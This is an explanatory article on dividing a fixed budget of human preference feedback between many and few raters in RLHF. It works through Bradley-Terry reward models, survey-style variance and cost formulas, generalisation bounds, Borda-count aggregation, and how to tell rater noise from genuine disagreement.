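# Many raters or few: dividing a fixed budget of human feedback when preferences differ

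## Raters, queries and a fixed budget

Preference learning trains a system on people's choices between options. People who can't write down what makes an answer helpful, or how a robot arm should move over a crowded table, can usually look at two examples and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference learning, turns many such choices into a numerical score called the reward, then trains a language model or a robot to get a high reward.

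Each choice takes up somebody's time. A developer with a budget of a thousand choices could ask one person a thousand questions, ask a thousand people one question each, or do something in between. Because people want different things, these options produce different data. If everybody wanted the same thing, the decision would be mostly a matter of convenience.

### What a rater sees and what the system records

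A rater is a person, or in many experiments a simulated person, whose answers serve as training data. In a preference query, the rater sees two options and judges which is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two replies to a question from their own ChatGPT history side by side and compared them on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". In robotics, the options are movements. In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), they are paths of a robot arm over a tabletop, and the rater picks the one the arm should have taken.

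*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) represents each comparison as a context, two options and a label z, which is 1 if the rater preferred the first option and 0 otherwise. It also includes an identifier for the rater, which conventional RLHF leaves out. The identifier need only show which answers came from the same person, not who that person is.

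Not every answer is used in training. *Memory-Aware* collected 972 first-time judgments, discarded 151 on quality grounds, and then fitted its model to the 291 in which the rater expressed a clear preference.

### From answers to scores

A reward model is a learned function that gives each option a score, r, so that preferred options score higher. Most work connects scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

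P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a robot carries a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. Path A stays well away from the laptop and scores 2.0. Path B passes close to it and scores 0.6. The difference is 1.4, so under the model, a rater picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.4), or about 0.80. Only the difference matters, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the probability at 0.80.

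Fitting uses the same formula to estimate unknown scores from known answers. A training algorithm adjusts the reward model until the answers that raters gave become as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.22 when a rater picks A and 1.62 when a rater picks B, and an answer of B pushes the two scores closer together. Earlier statistical work, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews, shows that this procedure recovers the true scores when the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. That is a strong condition. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares the textbook's title, note that the standard formula assumes a single preference mechanism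 common to all raters.

The score usually combines a representation, which is a list of numbers (features) describing the option, with a set of weights that determine how much each feature counts. In the simplest version, the score is the weighted sum of the features. For the robot, the features might be the distance from the laptop and the height above the table. For a language model, they are internal quantities computed from the text, and LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 of them. Liu and colleagues show that once the features are fixed, finding the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features.

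### Disagreement and noise

Two people can want different things from the same robot. In examples from Bobu and colleagues, one person wants the robot to keep a mug well away from a laptop in case it spills, while another, whose mug holds only an espresso, wants it close to the laptop so that the rest of the table stays clear. Neither preference is a mistake. Participants in the study behind *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) differed similarly over how far a robot should hold kitchen utensils from a person. One wanted spoons and spatulas about a hand's length away, and another did not care how far away they were. Preferences that differ between people in a stable way like this are called heterogeneous.

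Noise shows up when one person answers the same question twice and gives different answers. Ten of the *Memory-Aware* participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 repeats. The rate was 73.9% when the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better". The sample is small, but the overall rate is about what the Bradley-Terry model would predict. Leaving ties aside, a rater who picks A with probability 0.80 on each occasion gives matching answers with probability 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68.

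Some answers from raters may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of conversations with language models, for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to identical exchanges in which the model answered "Hello" with a stock greeting.

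If 800 of 1,000 people pick path A, the tally doesn't show whether individuals vary in their answers or differ from one another. Everyone might lean mildly towards A and pick it four times in five, or 800 people might always want A and 200 always want B. Only asking the same people again would distinguish these cases. In the first, 68% would repeat their answer, and in the second, everyone would.

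The distinction also affects how to model raters. A common method, which Liu and colleagues describe, multiplies the score difference by each rater's reliability, β. With β = 0.5, the probability of picking path A in the example falls from 0.80 to 0.67. The probability approaches one half as β shrinks towards zero, but stays above one half for any positive β. So β can describe a careless rater, but not a careful one who wants the mug by the laptop.

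In practice, noise and differences in taste can be hard to tell apart. A person who wants the mug far from the laptop on most days, but near it when it holds espresso, looks noisy to a system that never records what is in the mug. Conversely, Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply their own reading consistently. Their answers then look like a stable difference in taste, when the cause is the wording of the question.

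### Dividing 1,000 queries

Write m for the number of raters, n for the number of queries that each of them answers, and N for the query budget, the total number of answers. If everyone answers equally many, then

N = m × n

and a split is a choice of m and n for a given N. Barreto and colleagues describe the collection as a random procedure: draw a rater from the population, draw n contexts for that rater with two responses to each, record the n answers, and repeat the whole thing m times. Two answers from one rater are not independent of each other, because both carry that rater's tastes.

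A budget of 1,000 queries allows, among others, these four splits.

| Split (m × n) | Who answers | Pairs of answers that share a rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | one person, at great length | 499,500 |
| 10 × 100 | ten people, a long session each | 49,500 |
| 50 × 20 | fifty people, a short session each | 9,500 |
| 1,000 × 1 | a thousand people, one question each | 0 |

The last column counts the opportunities to compare one person's answers with each other, which is the only direct way to find out whether that person is consistent and what they individually want. The count is zero at 1,000 × 1, where each rater answers only once, and highest at 1 × 1,000. With only one rater, however, there is no way to observe disagreement between people.

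None of these cases is purely theoretical. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a method for a single annotator and leaves multiple annotators to future work. Bobu and colleagues simulated budgets of up to 1,000 preference queries, giving them all to one simulated human or dividing them equally among 10 or 50. These three allocations, at the full budget, are the first three rows of the table. Real datasets vary just as widely in their number of raters. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from curated comparisons. *MixDPO* (2026) reports about 115 raters for Anthropic HH, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot replies, and more than 1,500 for PRISM.

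Feedback budgets are limited because each answer takes time and money. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to judge, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. At those rates, 1,000 answers cost $100 to $700 and take from just under 3 hours to more than 80.

The identity N = m × n simplifies this in two ways. It assumes that every answer uses the same share of the budget, whoever gives it, but in real studies each new rater also uses some of the budget. The *Memory-Aware* participants had to assemble a personal profile before they judged anything, and the volunteers in a user study by Bobu and colleagues practised on unrecorded queries before they answered the recorded ones. With tasks like these, a 1,000 × 1 split would require a thousand introductions to collect a thousand answers. The identity also treats all answers as equally informative. In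 Liu and colleagues' formula, the information in a query is a product that includes the factor P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the rater picks the first option. That factor is 0.25 for a toss-up, 0.16 for the two mug paths, and about 0.01 for a choice that 99 raters in 100 would make the same way. A thousand well-chosen queries can therefore provide much more information than a thousand carelessly chosen ones, under any split.

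### What to learn, and whom to test it on

Liu and colleagues consider deciding what to estimate the central difficulty when raters differ. They mention an average, a reward for a subgroup, a personal reward and a robust compromise. Three targets are enough to show why it matters how the budget is divided.

The first option is to use one reward for everyone. The developer pools all N answers, ignores who gave them, and fits a single model (a pooled reward model). Barreto and colleagues explain that this approach assumes the probability the model assigns to a choice represents the average probability of that choice across the whole population. The average is a sensible target only if the raters resemble the people the system will serve.

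A developer may instead want a reward for each rater. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each user's own answers, so one rater's answers don't improve the model for any other. The 10 × 100 split then gives ten models fitted to 100 answers each, and the 1,000 × 1 split gives a thousand models fitted to one answer each.

The third target is a set of features that many people's preferences share. Barreto and colleagues write the reward of person h for an option as

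r_h = w_h · φ

where φ is the list of features, the same for everyone, and w_h holds that person's rater weights. Take the two mug paths again, with distance from the laptop and height above the table each on a scale from 0 to 1. Path A has features (0.8, 0.4) and path B has (0.1, 0.4). A rater who fears spills might have weights (2, 1), which reproduces the scores of 2.0 and 0.6 and an 80% chance of choosing A. The espresso drinker, with weights (−2, 1), scores the paths at −1.2 and 0.2 and chooses A only 20% of the time. They disagree about the paths, yet the same two features describe what both of them care about. A system that has learned φ can take on a newcomer by holding the features fixed and fitting only the weights to a few of that person's answers, a step known as adaptation. Bobu and colleagues are after shared features as well, though they prefer to get them by asking which two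 of three paths are most alike.

A developer can test a reward model on the raters who supplied its training data, using questions they have not yet answered. Barreto and colleagues call success on this test intra-user generalisation. They focus on inter-user generalisation, which means predicting the choices of anyone in the population, including people who supplied no training data. The *Memory-Aware* team put each participant's answers entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, so its model had to predict new people's choices without any of their answers. Other methods use a few answers from each new person to adapt the model, and those answers are in addition to N.

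The remaining option is to test whether the model correctly predicts the share of the population that prefers A. Success on this test can differ sharply from success with individuals. If half the population fears spills and half drinks espresso, with the weights above, the average probability of choosing path A is exactly 0.50. A model that outputs 0.50 for everyone matches the population average but doesn't help decide where any particular person wants the mug.

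The best of the four splits may differ between combinations of target and test group, because the error in what is learned can depend on m and n separately, not just on their product.

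## Why more raters give a better estimate of the average preference

The average preference of a population is the simplest of the three targets to analyse, because the error in an average has an exact formula. Under that formula, a fixed number of answers gives a smaller error when more raters each answer fewer queries.

### The variance of an average

Suppose every answer yields a number between 0 and 1, such as a five-point comparison rescaled so that "B much better" counts as 0 and "A much better" as 1. Let μ be the population's average. Rater i has a personal average that differs from μ by some amount u_i, and each answer differs from that personal average by a further amount e_ij:

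answer_ij = μ + u_i + e_ij

The variance of u_i across the population is the between-rater variance, B. The variance of e_ij is the within-rater variance, W. W includes variance from carelessness and from some questions having a clearer answer than others.

Now average all N = m × n answers. Each u_i occurs in n of them, so it enters the average with weight n/N, which is 1/m. Each e_ij occurs once and has weight 1/N. If the raters are a random sample and the errors are independent, each variance counts in proportion to its squared weight:

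Var = m × B/m² + mn × W/(mn)² = B/m + W/(mn)

The second term, W/N, is the same for every split of a given budget, so only the first term changes with the split. With B = 0.01 and W = 0.04 (standard deviations of 0.1 between raters and 0.2 within one rater's answers), the four splits of 1,000 queries compare as follows.

| Split (m × n) | B/m | W/(mn) | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent answers |
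|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.01004 | 5 |
| 10 × 100 | 0.001 | 0.00004 | 0.00104 | 48 |
| 50 × 20 | 0.0002 | 0.00004 | 0.00024 | 208 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.00005 | 1,000 |

The last column gives how many answers from different people would be equally precise. Survey statisticians calculate this from the intraclass correlation, ρ = B/(B + W), which is the share of the total variance that lies between raters and is 0.2 in this example. Taking n answers from each rater multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + ρ(n − 1). *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, by Pettersson and Sisouphanthong, applies the same formula to households in the same village. For one rater and 1,000 queries the factor is about 201, so the thousand answers are about as precise as five from different people.

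Asking the same raters more questions doesn't help much. Doubling the budget for a single rater would cut W/(mn) from 0.00004 to 0.00002 but leave the 0.01 from differences between raters unchanged. Even with unlimited questions, the developer would know that person's average perfectly but would still typically miss the population's by about 0.1. Ten raters who each answered unlimited questions would give a variance of 0.001, the same as fifty raters who each answered one.

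In the earlier tally, 800 of 1,000 people chose path A. If their disagreement is all noise, at one extreme, B is 0 and W is 0.16, and all four splits give the same variance, 0.00016. If it is all difference in taste, at the other extreme, B is 0.16 and W is 0, so a single rater gives an estimate of 100% or 0%, however many times they answer the question. With a thousand raters the variance is 0.00016 in both cases, so a developer who wants only the average doesn't need to know whether the disagreement comes from noise or taste.

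The questions, like the raters, have to be a random sample. If a thousand raters all answer the same question, their answers show only what the population thinks about that question. The collection procedure in Barreto and colleagues avoids this by drawing fresh contexts for each rater.

### How much the extra raters help

The same algebra applies whenever measurements come in groups. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026), the groups are prompts instead of raters, and the measurements are a model's responses instead of raters' answers. For a fixed number of responses, the variance is lowest with one response per prompt, provided that prompts differ at all and that using a new prompt takes no more of the budget than reusing an old one.

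The size of the gain depends on how B compares with W. Psychologists face a similar choice between testing more participants and running more trials with each. *How Many Participants?* recounts Rouder and Haaf's analysis of this choice for reaction times. They showed that for a fixed total of trials, more participants always give a better chance of detecting an effect, but the advantage is small when trials vary much more than people do. They expected this to be the usual situation in such experiments, and concluded that researchers could often test fewer people for longer without losing much. Likewise, in the formula above, if the standard deviation between raters were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the variance at 50 × 20 would be only 5% higher than at 1,000 × 1.

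*Power Contours*, an article on planning psychology experiments, uses height as an example of the opposite situation, where one measurement with a tape is accurate and people differ a lot. The McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes the syllable a listener hears, is closer to height than to reaction time. In the simulations in *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated*, people differed from one another more than their own responses varied, and raising the number of trials per person from 10 to 1,000 did not affect the chance of detecting a difference between groups. Testing 150 participants with 2 trials each (300 responses) worked as well as testing 100 participants with 10 trials each (1,000 responses).

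The nearest evidence on which of these cases preference data resemble comes from ratings used to evaluate models. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that carried each rater's habits over from one item to the next with simulations that drew raters afresh for every item. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, including these habits raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 when the metric was mean absolute error. On a set of toxicity ratings, it rose from 9 to 20 under a design in which separate groups of raters each handled their own batch. The budget needed for a significant result also went up. The between-rater part was therefore large enough in those data that ignoring it would have led to recruiting too few people. However, these simulations tested whether one model scores better than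 another, and a preference dataset could have a different ratio of B to W.

### When each new rater costs something

One question per person is the best split only when people are free. Suppose that signing up a rater costs c_r, whatever that rater then does, and that each answer costs c_q. A budget C pays for C/(c_r + c_q × n) raters. Putting this number in place of m gives

Var = (B + W/n) × (c_r + c_q × n) / C

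Multiplied out, the numerator has four terms: B × c_r, W × c_q, B × c_q × n and W × c_r / n. Only the last two depend on n. One grows with n and the other shrinks, their product is constant, and their sum is therefore smallest where they are equal:

n* = √( (c_r / c_q) × (W / B) )

This result predates machine learning. *Determining Sample Sizes for Surveys with Data Analyzed by Hierarchical Linear Models* (Cohen, 1998) gives it for pupils within schools and credits it to Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow's 1953 textbook on survey sampling. *Statistical Analysis and Optimal Design for Cluster Randomized Trials* (Raudenbush, 1997) derives the same expression for experiments that assign whole schools or clinics to a treatment.

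Suppose a new rater needs 25 minutes for consent, instructions and practice, and each answer then takes one minute. The ratio of setup time to answer time is 25, W/B is 4 as before, and n* = √100 = 10. The options for a budget of 1,000 minutes are shown below. The variances are calculated using fractional numbers of raters, but the counts shown are rounded.

| Queries per rater | Minutes per rater | Raters | Answers | Variance of the average |
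|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 38 | 38 | 0.00130 |
| 5 | 30 | 33 | 167 | 0.00054 |
| 10 | 35 | 29 | 286 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 45 | 22 | 444 | 0.00054 |
| 100 | 125 | 8 | 800 | 0.00130 |

With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, eight people who answer 100 questions each give as much information about the average as 38 people who answer one each. Halving or doubling the optimal number of questions per person, n*, raises the variance by only about 10%. The optimum changes slowly with the cost of recruiting a person relative to asking a question, because it grows with the square root of that ratio. At the same correlation, Raudenbush tabulates optima of 3, 6 and 14 for cost ratios of 2, 10 and 50.

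A household survey in Laos in 2002–2003 illustrates the calculation with actual costs. Interviewers had to stay in each village for a month, and Pettersson and Sisouphanthong estimate that adding a rural village cost $149 and adding a household within it $24, a ratio of about 6. The survey took 15 households per village, mainly for practical reasons. For a quantity with an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the formula gives an optimum of 11 households, and the actual design was 98% as efficient as the optimal one. At a correlation of 0.2, the optimum is 5 households, and the actual design's efficiency falls to 75%. The survey measured many quantities with different correlations, so no single design was best for all of them. A preference dataset that covers both factual and political questions has the same problem.

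To use the formula, a developer must also know B, at least roughly, and can't estimate it from data with one answer per rater. Cohen shows that the best design for estimating B always has more answers per group than the best design for estimating the average, by a factor of at least √2. With a cost ratio of 25 and W/B = 4, his approximation gives about 16 queries per rater instead of 10. A small pilot that questions each rater repeatedly could provide an estimate, but B is hard to estimate well. Afshartous, whose work Cohen reviews, drew subsamples from a national survey of American eighth-graders and found that good estimates of the variances needed 320 schools, while 40 could be enough for regression coefficients.

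### A bound on the loss of a reward model

A reward model is not an average of ratings, but the measure of how well it fits is an average. The training loss is the mean penalty over the N answers collected. The true loss is the expected penalty on a new answer from a randomly chosen member of the population, which is the quantity the developer cares about and can't observe. Barreto and colleagues cap the logarithmic penalty and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, then ask how far apart the two losses can be. Their Proposition 1 states that for any given model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

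|true loss − training loss| ≤ (1/3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18 g m (W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

B is now the variance between raters' average penalties, and W is the variance of a single rater's penalty across queries, averaged over raters.

The difficulty in the proof is that answers from the same rater are not independent, so the standard inequalities don't apply to the N answers directly. The proof goes around this by averaging each rater's n penalties into a single number. The m numbers that result are independent, because the raters were separate random draws, and each lies between 0 and 1. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, then limits the probability that their mean is off by more than ε:

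P(gap > ε) ≤ 2 exp( −m ε² / (2V + 2ε/3) )

V is the variance of one rater's averaged penalty. By the law of total variance, V equals W/n, the average variance within raters, plus B, the variance between their averages. The last step is to set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve the quadratic equation for ε.

With δ = 0.05 and the variances used above, g is 3.69. We can compare the bound with the standard error, which is the square root of the variance in the first table.

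| Split (m × n) | Standard error | Bound from Proposition 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 0.100 | 2.49 |
| 10 × 100 | 0.032 | 0.27 |
| 50 × 20 | 0.015 | 0.073 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.007 | 0.020 |

The figure for a single rater is vacuous, since two losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. For ten raters, letting n go to infinity would lower the bound only from 0.274 to 0.273. Barreto and colleagues stress that the bound falls to zero at a rate of 1/√m as m grows, even with one answer per rater, but only approaches a constant as n grows.

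To see why they conclude that n = 1 is best for a fixed budget, replace m with N/n. The bound becomes

(1/3N) × [ g n + √( g² n² + 18 g N (W + nB) ) ]

and every term that contains n increases with it. Their advice is accordingly to draw as many raters as there are training examples, though they grant that this may not always be feasible.

The bound favors n = 1 partly because of the method of proof. If B is zero, all raters have the same average penalty, and the variance of the training loss is W/N under every split. The bound still rises with n, because the proof uses Bernstein's inequality with a rater's thousand answers treated as one draw that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This is also why the single-rater bound is above 2.4 whatever the variances are. The variance formula is the better guide to how much a split matters, and the proposition adds a guarantee that holds at a stated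 probability.

### From one model to a class of models

Proposition 1 concerns one model that the developer fixed before seeing the data. Training does something else: it searches through many models and keeps the one with the lowest training loss, which may have come out lowest partly by luck. Proposition 2 deals with the search. It compares the fitted model with the best model in the class, meaning the one with the lowest true loss:

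true loss of fitted model ≤ true loss of best model + 2 × min over α of [ ε_α + 2α ]

Here ε_α is the bound of Proposition 1 with g replaced by ln(2K/δ). K measures the size of the class, as the smallest number of models such that every other model in the class has a penalty within α of one of them on every possible answer. The logarithm contains K because the probability that at least one of K models has a large gap is at most K times the limit for a single model. It contains the factor of 2 because chance can make the fitted model look better than it is and can also make the best model look worse. B and W take their values from the model in the class whose penalties vary most.

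Because K appears inside a logarithm, a much larger class increases ε_α relatively little when there are many raters. With the same variances as before and K equal to one million, ε_α rises from 0.020 to 0.048 at 1,000 × 1. It rises from 0.073 to 0.27 at 50 × 20, and at 10 × 100 it passes 1 and becomes vacuous. So the search makes having many raters more valuable than Proposition 1 alone implies.

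Realistic classes can be far larger than a million, however. Proposition 3 gives a general upper limit on the logarithm of K, which grows in proportion to the number of people in the population times the number of possible comparisons. For 1,000 people, 100 comparisons and α = 0.1, the limit on the logarithm is about 230,000, and there is no guarantee with a budget of 1,000 answers. Useful guarantees need a class with more structure. Proposition 4 assumes logistic regression on numerical descriptions of the rater, the prompt and the responses, joined end to end. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the population, but on terms that shrink with √m and don't involve n. This class is of limited use for personal preferences, because a rater's description only adds a constant to the model's output and can't make a feature count for one person and against another.

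Neither proposition shows that one answer per rater is enough to learn what each rater wants. The robot's two mug paths, for example, differ in their distance from the laptop but are equally high above the table. A rater's choice between them gives a little information about the weight they put on distance and none about the weight they put on height. The training loss averaged over a thousand such raters can be close to the true loss even though each rater's weights remain unknown. How many answers each rater has to give is a separate calculation.

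The same issue arises when Barreto and colleagues extend Proposition 2 to people outside the training data, for a model that combines shared features with personal weights. They treat adaptation as part of the model, so it requires a set of answers from a person before it can make any prediction for them. If the set has 30 answers, the default in their experiments, a rater who contributes one answer to the loss has to give 31. In the cost formula, those 30 answers act like a recruitment fee. If the same set can be reused for every further question the rater is asked, the cost ratio is 30, and with W/B = 4 the best number of further answers per rater is about 11, so n = 1 is no longer the best choice.

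Proposition 2 also shows what a developer gains and loses by letting the model distinguish between raters. Suppose that 80% of people fear spills and choose path A with probability 0.80, while the other 20% choose it with probability 0.20. A model that can't tell them apart does best by predicting the average, 0.68. Its expected penalty, on the original logarithmic scale, is 0.54 for the majority and 0.99 for the minority, or 0.63 overall. A model with the right probability for each person has an expected penalty of 0.50 for everybody. Distinguishing between raters therefore lowers the best model's true loss from 0.63 to 0.50 and the between-rater variance of the penalty from 0.033 to zero. The bound itself doesn't necessarily improve, because it depends on the most variable model in the class. The drawback is a larger K. When everyone has the same preferences, the larger class has no offsetting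 benefit, and Barreto and colleagues conclude that the smaller class, which ignores who answered, is then often the better choice.

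## What a single pooled reward model learns when raters disagree

The variance formula and the bounds describe how close a fitted model comes to the best model in its class. If every model in the class gives everyone the same scores, even the best one serves some people badly, and collecting answers from more raters doesn't change that.

### The cost of choosing for everyone

Barreto and colleagues illustrate the problem with a subjective question to which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A system that can't tell its users apart could always give the majority's response, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time. Or it could give each response as often as people prefer it, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Under the second policy, users get the response they want 0.51² + 0.49² = 50.02% of the time.

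Extra raters do help to find the majority. With one answer from each of 1,000 people, the sample has about a 26% chance of favouring the minority's response, and with 10,000 people the chance falls to about 2%. But even a developer who knows the exact split can't please more than 51% of people with one response.

Barreto and colleagues put this as a game. A player picks one of two responses, a user then arrives at random, and the player scores a point if that user prefers the response picked. Write p for the probability that a particular user prefers the first response. The player's best expected score is max(E[p], 1 − E[p]), where E is the average over users. If the player may wait to see who the user is, the best expected score is the average of max(p, 1 − p), and

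E[max(p, 1 − p)] ≥ max(E[p], 1 − E[p])

How much the player gains by waiting depends on the population.

| Population | Choice before the user is known | Choice after |
|---|---|---|
| 51% always prefer the first response, 49% always the second | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Everyone prefers the first with probability 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 80% prefer the first with probability 0.80, 20% with probability 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
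| Half prefer the first with probability 0.90, half with probability 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the last row, people differ in how strongly they prefer an option, but they all lean the same way, so knowing who the user is doesn't change the choice. Personalisation helps only when people's preference probabilities fall on opposite sides of one half. The first two rows produce the same pooled data, even though personalisation adds 49 points in one and nothing in the other.

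### Borda count

The average preference analysed so far is an average of people's answers. It can differ from the average of their rewards, because an answer records which option someone prefers but not how much.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, a quantity from the voting rule of the same name. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the options it could be compared with. The result assumes unlimited data, comparisons that cover all pairs of options equally, and a model that can give each option any score.

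The reason lies in how the fit works. At the minimum of the training loss, each option's predicted wins, added up over its opponents, equal its actual wins. An option with more wins in total needs a higher score to match them. (The proof also covers a loss with a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a minimum exists.)

A case from their appendix has three options. Sixty percent of people value option A at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value option B at 3, and the other 10%, all of whom value A at 0, value B at 1. Everyone values option C at 2. Each person always picks the option they value more. The last column below gives the scores from a Bradley-Terry fit to the resulting choice percentages, with C's score set to zero.

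| Option | Average utility | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 | 0 |

(The Borda count also compares each option with itself, which counts as half a win.) A majority prefers A to each of the others, and A has more than twice the average utility of B. The pooled model still ranks B first because B beats C so often, and it gives A a 46% chance of beating B, although 60% of people prefer A. No three scores can reproduce all the percentages in the table, since scores that matched 60% for A over B and 90% for B over C would imply 93% for A over C.

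Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the two orders coincide when people's departures from the average utility are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option. The example is far from meeting this condition, because opinions about A range from 0 to 10 while everyone agrees about C.

It is debatable whether average utility is the better target. In another of their examples, most users of a college admissions assistant are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, while the few who qualify need the information badly. Average utility favours mentioning the grant, whereas Borda count favours leaving it out. But they warn that average utility gives the most influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

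Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give a technical argument for averaging in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Choices reveal only differences in reward, so many sets of rewards fit the same choices. They show that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards for each option gives the same final ranking for all of those sets. This rules out, for example, ranking each option by the reward of whoever likes it least. Equal weights are then the natural default, though they call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question.

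An option's Borda count depends on its opponents, so it isn't a combination of this kind and can change with the mix of options in the dataset. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, half the population gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. But as the third response's share of the options shown rises from 2% to 4%, the first response overtakes the second in the pooled model, even with unlimited data. To see how common this is, they estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the mix of options could alter the Borda order for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

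Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on a language model. In Anthropic HH, raters judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion, so that a prompt's topic wouldn't reveal which criterion applied. They then tested each reward model on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. A model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, one trained on harmlessness alone in 3.7%, and the pooled model in 25.1%. The harmlessness model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 49.5%, no better than chance, while the pooled model's was 68.2%. The disagreement in this experiment was between two sets of instructions, and a language model supplied many of the labels, so the figures don't measure how much real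 raters' tastes conflict.

### What one rater leaves out

A single rater's answers don't need to be aggregated with anyone else's. If they follow the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model trained on enough of them recovers that person's reward, and the order of the options no longer depends on which alternatives appeared in the data. The 1 × 1,000 split is right for a system that will serve only this person.

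When a system trained on one rater's feedback serves other people, the result depends on who that rater is. In the 51/49 case, a randomly chosen rater agrees with a random user 50.02% of the time. No pool can do better than 51%, so a developer who must give everyone the same response loses less than one percentage point on average by asking only one person. Pooling helps more when there is a clear majority. With an 80/20 split, a single rater agrees with a random user 68% of the time, while a large pool satisfies 80% of users.

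The more lasting problem is with features the rater ignores. Suppose the robot's only rater has weights of (2, 0), so that distance from the laptop matters and height above the table doesn't. When two paths differ only in height, this rater chooses at random. If a designer supplied both features in advance, the fitted weight on height will be close to zero, and a newcomer who cares about height can raise it. But if the model has to learn its features from the rater's answers, representing height doesn't improve the fit, and the newcomer can't recover a missing feature by changing the weights.

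Pooling can also hide a feature that matters to every rater. If half the raters fear spills and half drink espresso, as in the earlier example, their answers cancel out on paths that differ only in distance, and the pooled model treats distance as irrelevant. In this case, a developer who recorded which answers came from the same person can still recover the hidden preferences from the answers.

### Telling noise from disagreement

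If 70% of answers favour A, the disagreement could come entirely from noise or entirely from differences in taste, as with the earlier tally of mug paths. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that one answer each from anonymous raters can't distinguish these cases, however many raters there are. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the 70% share fixes the population mean at 0.40. But the variance between people's personal means can be anything from 0 (all noise) to 1 − 0.40² = 0.84 (all taste) without changing the distribution of the answers.

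With a second answer from each rater, three populations that share the 70% figure look different.

| Population | Answers for A | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves | Variance between personal means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.70 | 70% | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Half pick A with probability 0.90, half with probability 0.50 | 70% | 58% | 66% | 0.16 |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 70% | 58% | 100% | 0.84 |

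Saravanan and colleagues prove that the variance in the last column is always twice the gap between the two agreement rates. For any one person, the two answers are independent and have the same mean, so their expected product is the square of that mean. Averaging this square over people and subtracting the square of the population mean gives the variance between people.

Pure noise is easy to tell apart from pure differences in taste. If ten people answer twice and their disagreement is pure noise, there is a 0.4% chance that all ten repeat their first answer. But telling 58% agreement from 66% takes hundreds of repeated pairs. The result also assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgment. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make noise look like taste. The three-day gap in the *Memory-Aware* study reduces this risk.

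Even with repeated answers, we can't tell whether the people in the middle row who pick A half the time have a weak preference that changes from moment to moment, or no preference and a form that forces them to choose. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "no preference" option distinguishes these cases. They tested their estimators only on data simulated from their own model, so the experiments confirm the algebra but don't show how people behave.

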